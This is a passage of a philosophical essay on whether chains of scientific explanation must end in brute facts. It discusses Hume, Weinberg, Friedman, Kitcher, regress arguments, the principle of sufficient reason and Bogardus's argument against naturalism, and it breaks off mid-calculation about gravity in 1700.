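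Some of these facts may not follow from any law. Kepler tried to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from the geometry of regular solids, but those sizes were accidents of how the solar system formed. Weinberg thinks the constants of nature might be similar accidents, if our big bang is one of many and the constants differ among them. We would then find ourselves where the constants allow life, just as we find ourselves on a planet at a comfortable distance from its star.

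### Whether there is less left to explain

Hume listed four principles. Physicists now list at least 19 numbers besides their laws, but they leave fewer facts unexplained. Hume's "elasticity" named a tendency without determining how stiff copper, glass or oak was, so someone had to measure each separately. The same was true of how firmly each substance held together. Physicists now trace all these facts to the same few laws and constants, together with which atoms each substance contains and how they are arranged.

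Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that scientific explanation consists in this sort of progress. We understand the world better when we have to accept fewer independent phenomena without explanation. If physicists had deduced only the gas law from the mechanics of molecules, he says, they would have exchanged one unexplained fact for another. But they also deduced how fast gases diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them, and the same mechanics covers planets and falling stones.

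Friedman can therefore answer the complaint that science only exchanges one puzzling phenomenon for another. The new phenomenon may be just as puzzling as the old ones, but it replaces several of them. This has some force as a reply to Hume, because we know more when fewer questions are left unanswered.

The reply needs a way to count phenomena, and Friedman saw that this was difficult. Anyone could join the gas law to Kepler's laws with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman proposed that a law is really several laws if we could have enough evidence for each part without having enough for the whole. The gas law and Kepler's laws still count separately when someone joins them, because astronomers can establish Kepler's laws without studying gases. On this definition, a law explains others if adding it lowers the count.

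In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober describe a counterexample to Friedman's definition that the philosopher Philip Kitcher found in 1976. The gas law and the first law of thermodynamics (the conservation of energy) jointly explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. We can establish each law separately, so they count as two. But Friedman's definition allows only single laws to explain, so it wrongly implies that the pair explains nothing. Roche and Sober show that a small change to the definition would avoid this problem.

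They think the appeal to evidence is a more serious fault. If one astronomer has measured the planets' orbits and another knows them only by deducing them from Newton's laws, then by Friedman's definition the laws explain the orbits for the first astronomer but not for the second. This seems wrong, because whether one law explains another shouldn't depend on who has measured what.

In place of counting laws, Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts *argument patterns*. A pattern is an outline of a deduction with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling the blanks. The estimate for copper used a pattern of this kind:

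1. The atoms of substance S have energy *U*(*r*) at separation *r*.
2. *U* is lowest at separation *a*, where its curvature is *k*.
3. So the stiffness of S is about *k*/*a*.

The instructions would be to replace S with the name of a solid and *U* with the energy curve that quantum mechanics gives for its atoms. The pattern works for copper, iron and many other solids. Each solid still needs its own premise, so the number of premises does not fall much, but the premises are all of one type. Kitcher therefore says that science reduces the number of *types* of fact that we must accept as brute. He calls a set of deductions more unified if it reaches more conclusions with fewer patterns. The patterns must also be *stringent*, meaning that they tightly limit what may fill the blanks. Otherwise one pattern, such as "P and Q, therefore P", could yield almost any conclusion.

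Kitcher's theory describes the history of Hume's principles better than Friedman's, but he gives no general rule for comparing how stringent two patterns are, or for weighing stringency against the number of patterns. Roche and Sober also endorse the philosopher James Woodward's objection that, on Kitcher's theory, only the most unifying explanation of a fact counts as an explanation. If so, we could no longer explain the bounce of a ball by its elasticity once physicists had explained it by quantum mechanics. That is hard to believe, and it would mean that every explanation in a chain except the last was a mistake.

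Shaffer objects that both theories require searching all our beliefs for their simplest arrangement, which nobody has the computing power to do. But a local comparison may be enough. We don't need to survey all of science to see that accepting each metal's stiffness as a separate fact leaves more unexplained than deriving the stiffness of every metal in the same way.

### Whether explanations converge

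Three of Hume's four principles, elasticity, cohesion and impulse, turned out to have the same source. They all depend on electrons and nuclei, which obey quantum mechanics and attract or repel one another electrically. Gravity is still separate. Weinberg thinks explanations converge like this throughout science. If we draw an arrow to each generalisation from the one that explains it and trace the arrows backwards, they seem to come from a common source. He says that anyone who keeps asking why will eventually get down to the very small.

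He presents this as a discovery because it could have turned out otherwise. In the 1920s and 1930s, Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger, two founders of quantum mechanics, thought that physics as then understood could not account for living things. If biologists had found laws of life that did not follow from the behaviour of molecules, the arrows would have led back to at least two sources. Mill's argument about sensations, if sound, is a counterexample of this kind, since he held that each distinguishable sensation needs its own ultimate law.

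Explanations might also run in a circle. If we could explain the constants of nature only by saying that observers could not exist without them, then physics would explain observers, who would in a sense explain physics. Weinberg considers this possible but unwelcome.

It can also be hard to say which of two laws explains the other. Newton's laws explain Kepler's, but Newton and others deduced the law of gravity from Kepler's laws. Weinberg says that the explaining law must be more fundamental, but he cannot define "fundamental" exactly. It cannot mean "more general", because Kepler's laws also apply to electrons around a nucleus, where gravity hardly matters, to the extent that classical mechanics applies there. Physicists agree on clear cases without a definition, but they do not agree on whether gravitons explain general relativity or the reverse.

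Some physicists deny that particle physics is more fundamental than other branches of physics. Weinberg reports that Philip Anderson, who studied solids, more or less denied this when he testified to the US Congress in 1987. Some large-scale behaviour of solids hardly depends on what their parts are like, and Weinberg accepts that such behaviour needs its own concepts. He claims only that solids behave as they do because of their particles, and Hume's list supports this narrower claim.

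### The stopping claim and the experience claim

Hume was wrong that inquiry would probably stop at his four principles, but it may still stop somewhere. Weinberg thinks that physicists will eventually reach a few simple laws that they cannot explain. Apart from deeper laws, the only explanation he can imagine is a proof that no other laws are mathematically consistent. But he points out that physicists can already describe consistent laws that do not hold in our world, including a set that would produce a universe with nuclear particles but no atoms.

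This is also a good reason to accept Hume's other claim, that we could know even a final principle only by experience. Even general relativity, the best case against that claim because Einstein found it largely by reasoning, depended on experience. He began from the observed fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, and the theory still had to pass tests it could have failed. It accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had left unexplained, and astronomers later confirmed its prediction of how far the sun bends starlight.

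Hume asked his readers to imagine billiard balls behaving differently, and one might doubt whether what they imagine is coherent. Dyson's calculation is harder to dismiss because he worked out in detail what would happen if electrons did not obey the exclusion principle. He found that solid objects would collapse into one another, but he found no contradiction, and we need observation to know that our world is not like that.

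## Whether a chain of explanations can avoid an unexplained end

Physicists have replaced Hume's four principles with others that they cannot yet explain. If they explain those, it will be by means of something further, and the same question will come up again. The regress argument sets out where this could lead:

1. If a fact has an explanation, some fact explains it.
2. One can ask what explains that further fact.
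3. If nothing does, the chain has stopped at a brute fact.
4. If something does, one can ask what explains that, and so on.
5. So the chain stops at a brute fact, goes on for ever, returns to a fact it has already passed through, or reaches a fact that explains itself or needs no explanation.

Anyone who concludes that there must be brute facts has to rule out all the other options.

### Aristotle on proof

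Aristotle discusses a version of the argument that concerns proof in *Posterior Analytics*. He held that a proper proof starts from premises that are prior to the conclusion and better known. Some of his opponents inferred that scientific knowledge is impossible. They argued that if every premise needs a proof from earlier premises, nobody can get through the infinite series, and if the series stops, its first premises are unproved and therefore mere suppositions. Others thought that everything could have a proof, because proofs can be circular.

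Aristotle agreed that nobody can get through an infinite series, but he held that we know some first premises directly, so not all knowledge comes from proof. He rejected circular proof because a premise cannot be both prior and posterior to the same conclusion. If A implies B and B implies A, it follows only that if A is true, A is true, and anyone could "prove" anything that way.

Aristotle's objection to infinite series is about knowledge and does not apply to explanation. A person who needed endlessly many premises would never finish a proof, but a cup can break without anyone first going through all the reasons why it breaks. His objection to circles applies better, because we expect whatever explains a fact to be prior to it in some way. His own stopping points may not be brute facts, since they include definitions, and it is doubtful whether a definition needs explaining.

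### Chains that never end

In Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the character Demea argues that even if each event in an endless chain had a cause in the event before it, nothing would explain why this chain had existed from eternity rather than a different chain or none at all. Demea infers that there must be a God who exists necessarily.

Another character, Cleanthes, replies that explaining the parts is enough. If he told you the cause of each of twenty particles of matter, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of all twenty together. He says we group things into a whole by "an arbitrary act of the mind", which adds nothing to the world that could need a cause.

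The philosopher Paul Edwards gave another example in 1959, which the blog exapologist (2012) discusses. Five Inuit are standing on a street corner in New York. The first came to escape the polar cold, the second and third are her husband and son, the fourth answered an advertisement for a television job, and the fifth is a detective following the fourth. Once we know this, it would be silly to ask why the group is there.

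Philosophers call the general claim the *Hume–Edwards principle*: if you have explained every item in a collection, you have explained the whole collection. (*Against the Cosmological Argument* contends that this misrepresents what Hume wrote.) Pruss (2022), in *A cosmological argument from the Hume-Edwards Principle*, describes a counterexample in which a cannon fires a ball at noon. The ball's state at any later moment follows from its state halfway back to noon. There is always a moment halfway back, so each state after noon is explained by an earlier one that is also after noon. By the Hume–Edwards principle, the flight would then explain itself, without any mention of the cannon.

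A little algebra shows what this leaves out. Suppose the ball leaves the muzzle straight upwards at speed *u*, and only gravity slows it, by *g* metres per second every second. After *t* seconds its speed is *v*(*t*) = *u* − *gt*. It follows that

*v*(*t*) = *v*(*t*/2) − *gt*/2,
*v*(*t*/2) = *v*(*t*/4) − *gt*/4,

and so on without end. Each line explains a speed by an earlier speed, but *u* does not appear in any of them. The same equations hold for a ball that set off at 100 metres per second and for one that set off at 200. So the chain does not explain why the ball has these speeds rather than others. This is the same question that Demea asked about the universe, and here it is clearly a good one, because the gunner could answer it.

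A reader of Pruss's blog objected that a real cannon keeps pushing the ball briefly after noon, so the flight alone does not explain the ball's earliest states. Pruss (2013) answered that the issue is whether the chain explains itself. We can also avoid the objection by taking noon to be the moment the ball leaves the muzzle.

The examples of the particles and the street corner are convincing because some of the causes lie outside the group. The polar cold and the advertisement are not among the five people in New York. In an endless chain, every cause is itself part of the chain. A defender of Cleanthes could say that if the past is endless, nothing outside the chain can be cited, so Demea's question has no answer. That may be true, but then the existence of this chain rather than another is a brute fact, even though every event in it has an explanation.

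A third character, Philo, doubts that an endless chain would be worth having. Suppose we explain the world's order by a plan in God's mind. The ideas in that plan are also ordered, so we need a further plan to explain them, and "the first step, which we make, leads us on for ever". Hume compares this to the story of an Indian philosopher who rested the world on an elephant and then needed something for the elephant to stand on. Philo accepts explaining particular effects by more general causes, even if those causes stay unexplained, but he objects to explaining one thing by another that is just as particular and puzzling.

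An endless chain of explanations in physics could pass Philo's test for a long time, but perhaps not forever. Friedman valued explanations for reducing the number of unexplained phenomena, and because that is a whole number, it cannot keep falling. So an endless chain would either eventually stop reducing it or have to keep introducing new phenomena.

### Whether there is a lowest level

Karl Popper thought scientists should never treat an explanation as final. In *The Aim of Science* (1957), he wrote that every explanation can be explained further by a more general theory, and he rejected the search for "ultimate" explanations in terms of essences that explain themselves. He worried that belief in such essences would discourage people from asking useful questions, as when some of Newton's followers took gravity to be an essential property of matter. He also noted that a deeper theory often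 corrects the one it explains. For example, Newton's theory implies that planets attract one another, so they depart slightly from Kepler's ellipses.

This is good advice for scientists, but it does not show that explanations go on for ever, because we can always ask for a further explanation whether or not there is one.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2003 that the evidence leaves open whether nature has a lowest level. Physicists found that atoms consist of electrons and nuclei, nuclei of protons and neutrons, and protons and neutrons of quarks. Current theory treats electrons and quarks as having no parts, but chemists once thought the same of atoms. Schaffer's conclusion seems right, since a few discoveries of smaller parts don't show that there are infinitely many levels either.

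A chain of explanations could end even if the thing being explained could be divided without limit. An infinitely divisible fluid, for example, might obey the same law at every scale, and the explanation of its flow could end with that law.

Oberle (2024), in *The Regress and Ground of Being*, argues that explanations go on for ever, a view called *metaphysical infinitism*. These explanations are about grounds, not causes. One fact *grounds* another if the second holds in virtue of the first, as a desk exists in virtue of the arrangement of its parts. Oberle defends the claim that every fact has a ground and infers that no fact is fundamental.

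Most philosophers who write about grounding think that it must end. In 2010 Schaffer wrote that otherwise "being would be infinitely deferred, never achieved". The thought seems to be that dependent things borrow their existence as people borrow money, and that not everyone can be a borrower. But it isn't clear that existence is like money. The infinitist says that each thing in the chain exists and has a ground, which is not a contradiction. In *Janus-Faced Grounding* (2023), Frugé quotes Schaffer's remark and agrees that grounding must end, but accepts that an endless chain would not be incoherent.

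### Do laws explain the events they summarise?

Critics accuse one theory of laws of explaining things in a circle. Followers of Hume often hold that a law of nature is just a true generalisation with a special role in our reasoning. On this view, the law that copper expands when heated summarises what pieces of copper do, so each time a heated copper rod expands, it helps to make the law true. But scientists also use the law to explain why the rod expanded, so the law and the expansion seem to explain each other. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski (2023), in *Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws*, trace this objection to the philosophers David Armstrong and Tim Maudlin.

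Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that "explain" has two senses here. The events *metaphysically* explain the law, because its truth consists in their happening, while the law *scientifically* explains the events. Neither the law nor the events explain themselves in either sense, so there would be no circle.

Lange objected that the two kinds of explanation are connected. If one fact helps to ground a second, and the second helps to scientifically explain a third, then the first also helps to scientifically explain the third. For example, the pressure inside a balloon explains why it swells, and the collisions of molecules ground the pressure, so the collisions help to explain the swelling. By this principle, the copper rod's expansion helps to scientifically explain itself, because it helps to ground the law that helps to scientifically explain it.

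Lange's principle may have exceptions. Suppose that a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet tile. The tile is red in virtue of being scarlet, and the pigeon pecks because the tile is red. Some would deny that the pigeon pecks because the tile is scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. But the scarlet colour does seem to *help* explain the peck, and Lange's principle requires only that.

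Hicks avoids the circle in another way, by holding that only causes explain events. A beer is bitter because the brewer used a lot of hops, and the law that heavily hopped beers are bitter is not part of that explanation. Hicks compares causes to the premises of an argument and laws to the rules for drawing conclusions from them.

We have an independent reason to keep premises and rules apart. Logicians allow us to infer *q* from *p* together with "if *p*, then *q*". In his chapter in the *Blackwell Companion to Natural Theology* (2009), Pruss points out that if this rule were only another premise, we would need the rule again to use it, and so on forever.

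For the copper rod, Hicks would say that heat explains the expansion and that the law explains why heat explains it. The explanation is circular only if the expansion also depends on whatever makes heat explain it. Frugé defends a similar claim about grounding, arguing that if some particles make up a whole only because of a principle of composition, the whole depends on the principle as well as on the particles. If the same were true of causes, the expansion would depend on the law, which depends on the expansion. Hicks can answer that on the Humean view laws don't make anything happen, so the rod did not need the law to expand. This seems consistent, but it gives laws a smaller role in explaining the world than most scientists would expect.

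Even if Hicks is right, this theory of laws doesn't avoid an unexplained end. If laws only summarise events, they cannot explain why the whole pattern of events is as it is.

Two playing cards leaning against each other may be a real case of mutual explanation. Each stays up because the other supports it. But this doesn't explain why both cards are standing rather than lying flat. To explain that, we have to mention the person who stood them up.

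### Facts that might need no further fact

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick suggested that an ultimate principle might apply to itself. Suppose the principle P is "Every law-like statement with characteristic C is true". If P is a law-like statement with characteristic C, it follows that P is true. Nozick's idea was that if P is true, this derivation could explain why. He did not offer it as a proof of P, since P is one of its premises.

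One of his examples is the *principle of fecundity*, which implies that every possible world exists somewhere in reality:

1. Every possibility is realised.
2. One possibility is that every possibility is realised.
3. So that possibility is realised.

This is a little better than saying "A because A", because the principle explains itself in the same way as it explains everything else. But rival principles can do the same. The principle that only the simplest possibilities are realised would also explain itself if its truth were among the simplest possibilities. The two principles conflict, so at most one is true, and applying to itself would not explain why that one was true rather than the other. The cannonball's equations had the same weakness, since they hold for every starting speed.

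Yannic Kappes's *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation* (2022) challenges the first step of the regress argument, which says that if a fact has an explanation, some fact explains it. Sets, for example, depend on their members. The set that contains only Socrates exists because Socrates exists, and a set of two things exists because both of them do. The empty set has no members, so by the same rule it exists without anything else having to exist. This explanation uses a rule but no facts. Philosophers of grounding call a fact explained in this way *zero-grounded*, and distinguish it from an ungrounded fact, which no rule produces. Kappes thinks that "self-explanatory" should mean having an explanation of this kind, whose base is empty because it contains no facts.

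If this works, Oberle's inference fails, because every fact could have an explanation and the chain could still end at a fact with an empty base. But it is hard to explain why the rule holds. The logician Jon Litland proposes that facts about what would ground what are themselves zero-grounded. Frugé objects that this only begins another endless series, because we can ask what grounds each new fact about grounding. The clearest examples also come from logic and set theory, and it is hard to see what rule could produce the strength of gravity from nothing.

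Shamik Dasgupta's *Metaphysical Rationalism* (2016) sets aside some facts as not apt to be explained. A brick that appeared without a cause would be mysterious, but the fact that 2 + 2 equals 4 is not, because it is not apt to have a cause. Dasgupta thinks that facts about what it is to be a certain kind of thing are similarly not apt to have a ground. All other facts would have explanations that lead back to these facts.

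This extends to metaphysics what seemed true of bachelors, but such facts may not explain very much. We could know exactly what an electron is without knowing whether any exist. *Metaphysical Rationalism Requires Grounding Indeterminism* argues that views of this kind have a further drawback, because their supporters must accept that the same ground, in the same circumstances, might not have grounded what it does. Otherwise, if the first facts could not have been different, nothing that follows from them could have been different either.

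### The principle of sufficient reason

Rowe quotes Gottfried Leibniz's version of the principle of sufficient reason, which says that no fact is real and no statement true "unless there be a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* describes narrower versions. Some require a reason only for the existence of things, and others only for truths that could have been false.

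We seem to rely on the principle of sufficient reason all the time. If a market seller asks one customer for a dollar a pound and the next for ten dollars, both will want to know why, and few people would accept that there was no reason. Michael Della Rocca argues that if we demand an explanation in some cases, it is arbitrary not to demand one in others. In *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2023), he also defends an argument of Leibniz's that most philosophers think begs the question.

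But the line need not be arbitrary. We know from experience that sellers usually have reasons for their prices, whereas we have no such experience of how the basic laws of nature came to hold. Pruss worries that without the principle, we could answer any hard question in philosophy by saying "that's just a brute fact". But someone who thinks some facts are brute still needs evidence that a particular fact is one of them.

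### Van Inwagen's argument

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that if the principle of sufficient reason is true, nothing could have been otherwise. Jonathan Bennett also put forward this argument, and *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason* (Levey 2016) analyses it. In this argument, a *contingent* truth is one that could have been false, and a *sufficient reason* for a truth both explains and entails it.

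1. Let C be the conjunction of all contingent truths, that is, the single long statement made by joining them with "and".
2. C is contingent, because it would have been false if any of its parts had been false.
3. By the principle of sufficient reason, C has a sufficient reason. Call it G.
4. G is not a necessary truth, because G entails C, and whatever a necessary truth entails is also necessary.
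5. So G is contingent, which means that it is one of the truths in C.
6. Whatever explains C explains every truth in C. So G explains itself.
7. No contingent truth explains itself.
8. So there is no such conjunction as C.
9. If there were any contingent truths, there would be a conjunction of them all. So there are none.

Most philosophers are sure that some truths are contingent, so they take the argument to show that the principle is false and that at least one truth is brute. This would settle the matter if every step of the argument were secure.

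A few philosophers accept the conclusion that everything is necessary, as Baruch Spinoza did. In the *Dialogues*, Philo gives an example that makes this less strange. If you add up the digits of any multiple of nine, you get another multiple of nine. The digits of 369, for instance, add up to 18. It looks like chance or design, but it could not be otherwise, because

369 = (3 × 99 + 6 × 9) + (3 + 6 + 9).

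Nine divides the first bracket whatever the digits are, so it divides the whole number only if it also divides the sum of the digits. Philo wonders whether the order of nature is necessary in the same way, although no human algebra can show it. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. It would mean that the other sets of physical laws that physicists can describe, and that look consistent, are impossible for some reason nobody has found.

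Pruss attacks line 4 by denying that an explanation has to entail what it explains. Cream spreads through a cup of coffee because the random motion of molecules is very likely to spread it, though it could have stayed where it was. The planets move in near-ellipses because the sun's gravity is the main influence on them, but that would not be enough if some other influence interfered. We could add that nothing prevented the planets from moving in near-ellipses, but that practically puts what we are explaining into the explanation. Pruss compares this to saying that someone died because he died of being stabbed. If explanations need not entail what they explain, a necessary truth could explain a contingent one.

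This seems true of ordinary explanations, but it weakens the principle. A reason that leaves open whether C is true does not explain why C is true *rather than* false, which is what Leibniz wanted to know.

Line 6 has exceptions. A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left. The bite explains the conjunction "he used his left hand and the bomb went off", but it doesn't explain why the bomb went off. Pruss (2019) has a similar example but thinks van Inwagen's argument can be repaired. An explanation of a conjunction may fail to explain one part because it is irrelevant to it, but G can hardly be irrelevant to itself.

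A better objection to line 6 comes from grounding. A conjunction such as "*p* and *q*" holds in virtue of its parts, *p* and *q*. So the many truths in C could together ground C without any of them grounding itself. According to an abstract on the same blog (exapologist 2018, *McDaniel's New Critique of Grounding-Based Formulations of PSR*), more and more philosophers regard this as fatal to van Inwagen's argument, but Kris McDaniel thinks that a similar argument survives. *Plural grounding and the principle of sufficient reason* (2020) replies that the new argument needs a notion of many facts standing together in the grounding relation, and that no available notion is suitable. Even if the objection succeeds, explaining C by its parts is very close to Cleanthes's reply to Demea, and it doesn't explain why these contingent truths hold rather than others.

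Levey accepts the argument as far as line 8 but rejects line 9, on the grounds that there could be contingent truths without there being any such thing as *all* the contingent truths. The *ordinal numbers* are a similar case. They continue counting past the infinite, so that after all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. For any set of ordinals there is an ordinal outside it, so no set contains them all. Levey thinks the principle of sufficient reason has the same effect on contingent truths. The sufficient reason for any totality of them must be contingent and cannot be in that totality, so there is always another contingent truth outside it.

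*The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016) reaches the same result without assuming the principle, using Cantor's theorem that any collection has more subcollections than members. If joining the members of each subcollection of contingent truths with "and" gave us a different contingent truth, there would be more contingent truths than the supposed collection of them all contains. But this argument depends on how we count truths. From three unrelated truths we can form seven conjunctions, if we include each truth alone. If we treat logically equivalent statements as the same truth, joining those seven together gives us no further truths.

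Levey's reply does not depend on counting, but it requires us to give up the idea that there is a complete list of what is true, even one too long for anybody to write. The principle of sufficient reason itself seems to be about all truths, so its defenders would have to treat it as a rule that we can apply to any truths we are given, not as a statement about a complete collection of truths.

### What would have to be unexplained

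We can sharpen van Inwagen's argument by taking Leibniz's phrase "and not otherwise" seriously. Suppose there are contingent truths, and that we can speak of all of them together. Why do these hold, rather than some other set? A reason compatible with both sets would not answer this, so Pruss's reply to line 4 does not help. Nor can we cite the truths themselves, as the reply from grounding does, because we are asking why they hold. And a necessary truth that entailed them would make them necessary. So the question has no answer, even if each truth in the set has an explanation of some kind.

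One can avoid this conclusion only by saying that everything is necessary or that there is no such thing as all the contingent truths. Both claims are hard to believe, but nobody has found a contradiction in either, so no argument proves that something must be unexplained. There is still a good case that if the world could have been different, and there is a complete truth about how it is, then nothing explains why it is this way rather than another. This could be true even if explanations never came to an end.

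## Whether an unexplained starting point spoils the explanations built on it

Bogardus (2022), in *If naturalism is true, then scientific explanation is impossible*, argues that a chain of explanations fails if it ends in a brute fact, because a law that nothing explains cannot explain anything else. On this view, physicists who traced the stiffness of copper back to such a law would not have explained why copper is stiff. Bogardus uses this view to argue for something like a God.

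Bogardus argues against *naturalism*, roughly the view that all causes are natural. He uses *natural regularity* to mean a law of nature or a looser generalisation, such as "it often rains in winter". A fact *calls out for explanation* if it could have an explanation and a theory is worse for leaving it unexplained.

1. A scientific explanation succeeds only if a natural regularity plays an essential part in it.
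2. No explanation succeeds if an essential part of it calls out for explanation but has none.
3. So a scientific explanation succeeds only if its regularity does not call out for an explanation that it lacks.
4. If naturalism is true, every natural regularity calls out for explanation but has none.
5. So if naturalism is true, no scientific explanation succeeds.

Some scientific explanations obviously succeed, so Bogardus concludes that naturalism is false. By "has none" he means that no explanation exists, not that nobody has found one yet.

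### The turtle and the brick

Line 4 looks too strong, because physicists have explained many regularities, including the gas law. Bogardus defends it by working backwards from the last law in the chain. If that law is brute, then by line 2 it cannot explain the law that physicists derive from it. The derived law is then unexplained too, so it cannot explain the next one, and so on down to the gas law. Line 4 therefore depends on line 2. Without line 2, only the brute law at the end of the chain would be unexplained.

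Bogardus supports line 2 with a story. In a pre-scientific age, we wonder why the earth stays still, and a man tells us it rests on a motionless turtle. When we ask what keeps the turtle still, he says that nothing does and that there is no explanation. Bogardus thinks we then don't understand why the earth stays still, so the man has not explained it.

The turtle would be a poor explanation even if its position were not brute, though Bogardus sees nothing unusual about this example. Like the elephant in Hume's *Dialogues*, the turtle only replaces one puzzle with another of the same kind. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, covers planets, tides and falling stones. A fair test of line 2 needs an explanation that starts from a brute fact but is good in every other way.

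Audiences at Bogardus's talks suggested counterexamples, such as a pregnant mare that appears out of nowhere, for no reason, and gives birth to a colt. The mare still seems to explain where the colt came from. Bogardus denies this, and says that if a brick appeared from nowhere and flew through a window, we wouldn't really understand why the window was broken. Understanding why something happened means understanding an answer to the question "why?", and he thinks nobody can understand an answer that contains something brute.

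This argument uses "understand" in two senses. We can understand what an answer means, and we can understand why it is true. Anyone who hears that a brick hit the window understands what that means. The brick's lack of a cause only prevents us from understanding why it did. Suppose a boy throws an identical brick at an identical window next door, at the same speed. A glazier would explain both breaks by the impact and the spread of the cracks. The first brick's arrival remains unexplained, but it would be strange if the same explanation of the break succeeded next door and failed here.

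Physics may contain real examples. A Geiger counter clicks because a nearby atom has decayed. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why the atom decayed at that moment rather than a minute later, but the decay still explains the click. Bogardus could reply that chance events don't call out for explanation. But then he needs a reason why the last law of nature does call out for one, and he admits in a note that he cannot make a naturalist agree that it does.

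### What an explanation needs from its starting point

Bogardus is developing an idea of the philosopher Edward Feser, who wrote that a brute law has nothing to "impart" to the laws above it. This treats understanding as something a law must have before it can pass it on. Lipton rejects this view, saying that understanding isn't a substance that passes from the explanation to the thing explained, because we can use one fact to understand another without understanding the first.

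Lipton uses this point to test theories of what understanding is. If understanding something means finding it familiar, or seeing that it had to happen, then an unfamiliar fact, or one that could have been otherwise, might be unable to explain anything. The causal theory doesn't have this problem, because we can know that one event caused another without knowing what caused the first.

Bogardus can accept Lipton's example of the moon, because the match between its spin and its orbit has an explanation, even if many people don't know it. He objects only to facts that have no explanation. But the causal theory covers brute facts as well. Whether the brick broke the window depends on what happened when it hit the window, not on the brick's earlier history.

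In a blog post answering Bogardus, the historian and philosopher Richard Carrier argues that no science has ever required an explanation to be complete before counting it as successful. Taken alone, this misses Bogardus's point, since an incomplete explanation may still have a further explanation that no one has found yet. But it suggests a better objection. Doctors know that an infection explains a fever because of what they have learned about infections and fevers. They can't learn from that evidence whether the last law of physics is brute. If Bogardus were right, they could not know that they had explained the fever until someone had settled that question.

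Naturalists could also deny that there is a last law. Bogardus replies that an endless chain of explanations would explain nothing, because a deeper explanation would replace each one, so none would be the real explanation. For example, we might explain today's rain by saying that it often rains in winter, but he says the real explanation is meteorological, and a physical explanation then replaces the meteorological one.

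This argument also counts against Bogardus's own view. He thinks the laws of nature exist because a divine mind saw that they were good. If deeper explanations always replaced shallower ones, God's purpose would be the real explanation of the rain, and meteorology would explain nothing. Bogardus could say that only a scientific explanation can replace another scientific explanation, but he gives no reason for this limit. It is simpler to accept that both the season and the physics explain the rain.

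He also has to say why God chose these laws and not others. He suggests that God may have faced a hard choice in which no option was best. Nothing would then explain why God chose these laws over equally good ones, yet Bogardus objected to brute laws because they leave this kind of question unanswered.

### Is a brute fact a mystery?

Lange (2008) answered "Yes" when asked on a philosophy website whether some laws will always be "unexplained explainers". Like Weinberg, he doubts that the basic laws are the only possible ones. Even if slightly changing the constants of nature led to nonsense, such as probabilities above 100 per cent, laws of a completely different form might still be possible. Lange thinks an endless series of laws is possible, though disappointing. Otherwise, he sees no alternative to basic laws that could have been different and hold for no reason. He assumes that such laws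 would still explain other things.

Barnes thinks that brute facts themselves need not be mysterious. He criticizes several theories of explanation, including Friedman's and Kitcher's theories of unification, for treating every brute fact as a gap in scientific understanding. He argues that we have a gap only if there is an explanation we lack. If we knew that gravity's strength was brute, there would be nothing more to find out about why it had that strength. He even says we could explain a brute fact by stating that it is brute.

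Ludwig Fahrbach accepted the first part of this in 2005 but not the second. He imagines that someone, Smith, asks why a certain fact holds and learns that it is brute. Smith has not received an explanation, but Fahrbach thinks he understands the fact better because he no longer has an open question. If Smith also learned everything else about the fact and its place in nature, he would understand it completely.

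*Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* objects that Barnes and Fahrbach both confuse knowing more about the world with understanding why something is so. Smith used to believe that the fact had an explanation and now knows that it has none, but he still doesn't understand why it holds. The criticism is fair, and it means that nobody could fully understand a brute law the way we understand the gas law. But it doesn't help Bogardus, because a law we can't understand in this way may still help us understand other things.

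### Phrases that only stop the questions

A terminal can be bad for reasons unrelated to its being brute. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, and he answers that it has a *dormitive virtue*, or sleep-making power. His answer has some content, since it implies that the opium is responsible and not, for example, the wine a patient drank with it. But it does not explain how opium works, or anything else that opium does. Lipton worries about making the same mistake, because he finds it hard to say why causes explain their effects without answering that causes have the power to give understanding.

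Yudkowsky (2007), in *Semantic Stopsigns*, describes a child who asks where a rock came from. The child is told that it came from a boulder, the boulder from a mountain, the mountain from the bones of the giant Ymir, and Ymir from the great abyss. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the answer is "Never ask that question." Yudkowsky calls an answer a *semantic stopsign* if it keeps someone from considering the obvious next question. In a companion essay, *Explain/Worship/Ignore?*, he says we can explain, worship or ignore anything puzzling. Explaining it leads to a new puzzle, and we face the same choice again.

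One reader objected that people cannot pursue every question, so refusing to consider the next question indicates a stopsign, but merely failing to consider it does not. This correction seems useful. For example, Griffith left surface energy unexplained in his theory of fracture, but he did not discourage others from explaining it.

Yudkowsky stresses that whether a word is a stopsign depends on how a particular person uses it, not on the word itself. So the idea helps us judge people's habits more than the principles they stop at. We can judge a principle more directly by asking whether it rules anything out, whether it explains more than the case it was introduced to explain, and whether anyone can detect or measure what it refers to independently of that case.

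Hitchcock and Woodward make the question about scope more exact by counting an explanation as deeper if its generalisation would continue to hold under a wider range of changes. Galileo's rule that bodies fall with constant acceleration works near the ground, but Newton's law also works at the distance of the moon.

*A Reply to Nina Emery* (2022) defends the demand for independent detection. If the only evidence for an explanation is the fact it is meant to explain, we may doubt that explanation and even whether there is any explanation. Applied too strictly, this demand would exclude good explanations. For example, a galaxy's motion explains the red shift of its light, though that red shift may be essential evidence for the motion. Astronomers can check the connection between motion and shifted light by observing the sun. As the sun turns, one edge moves towards us and the other away, and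 the light from the two edges shifts in opposite directions. We should therefore ask for independent evidence of the kind of cause, but not of every instance of it.

### Gravity in 1700

Newton's gravity met all these demands in 1700, although nobody could explain it. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the moon should accelerate towards the earth at

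9.8/60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second.

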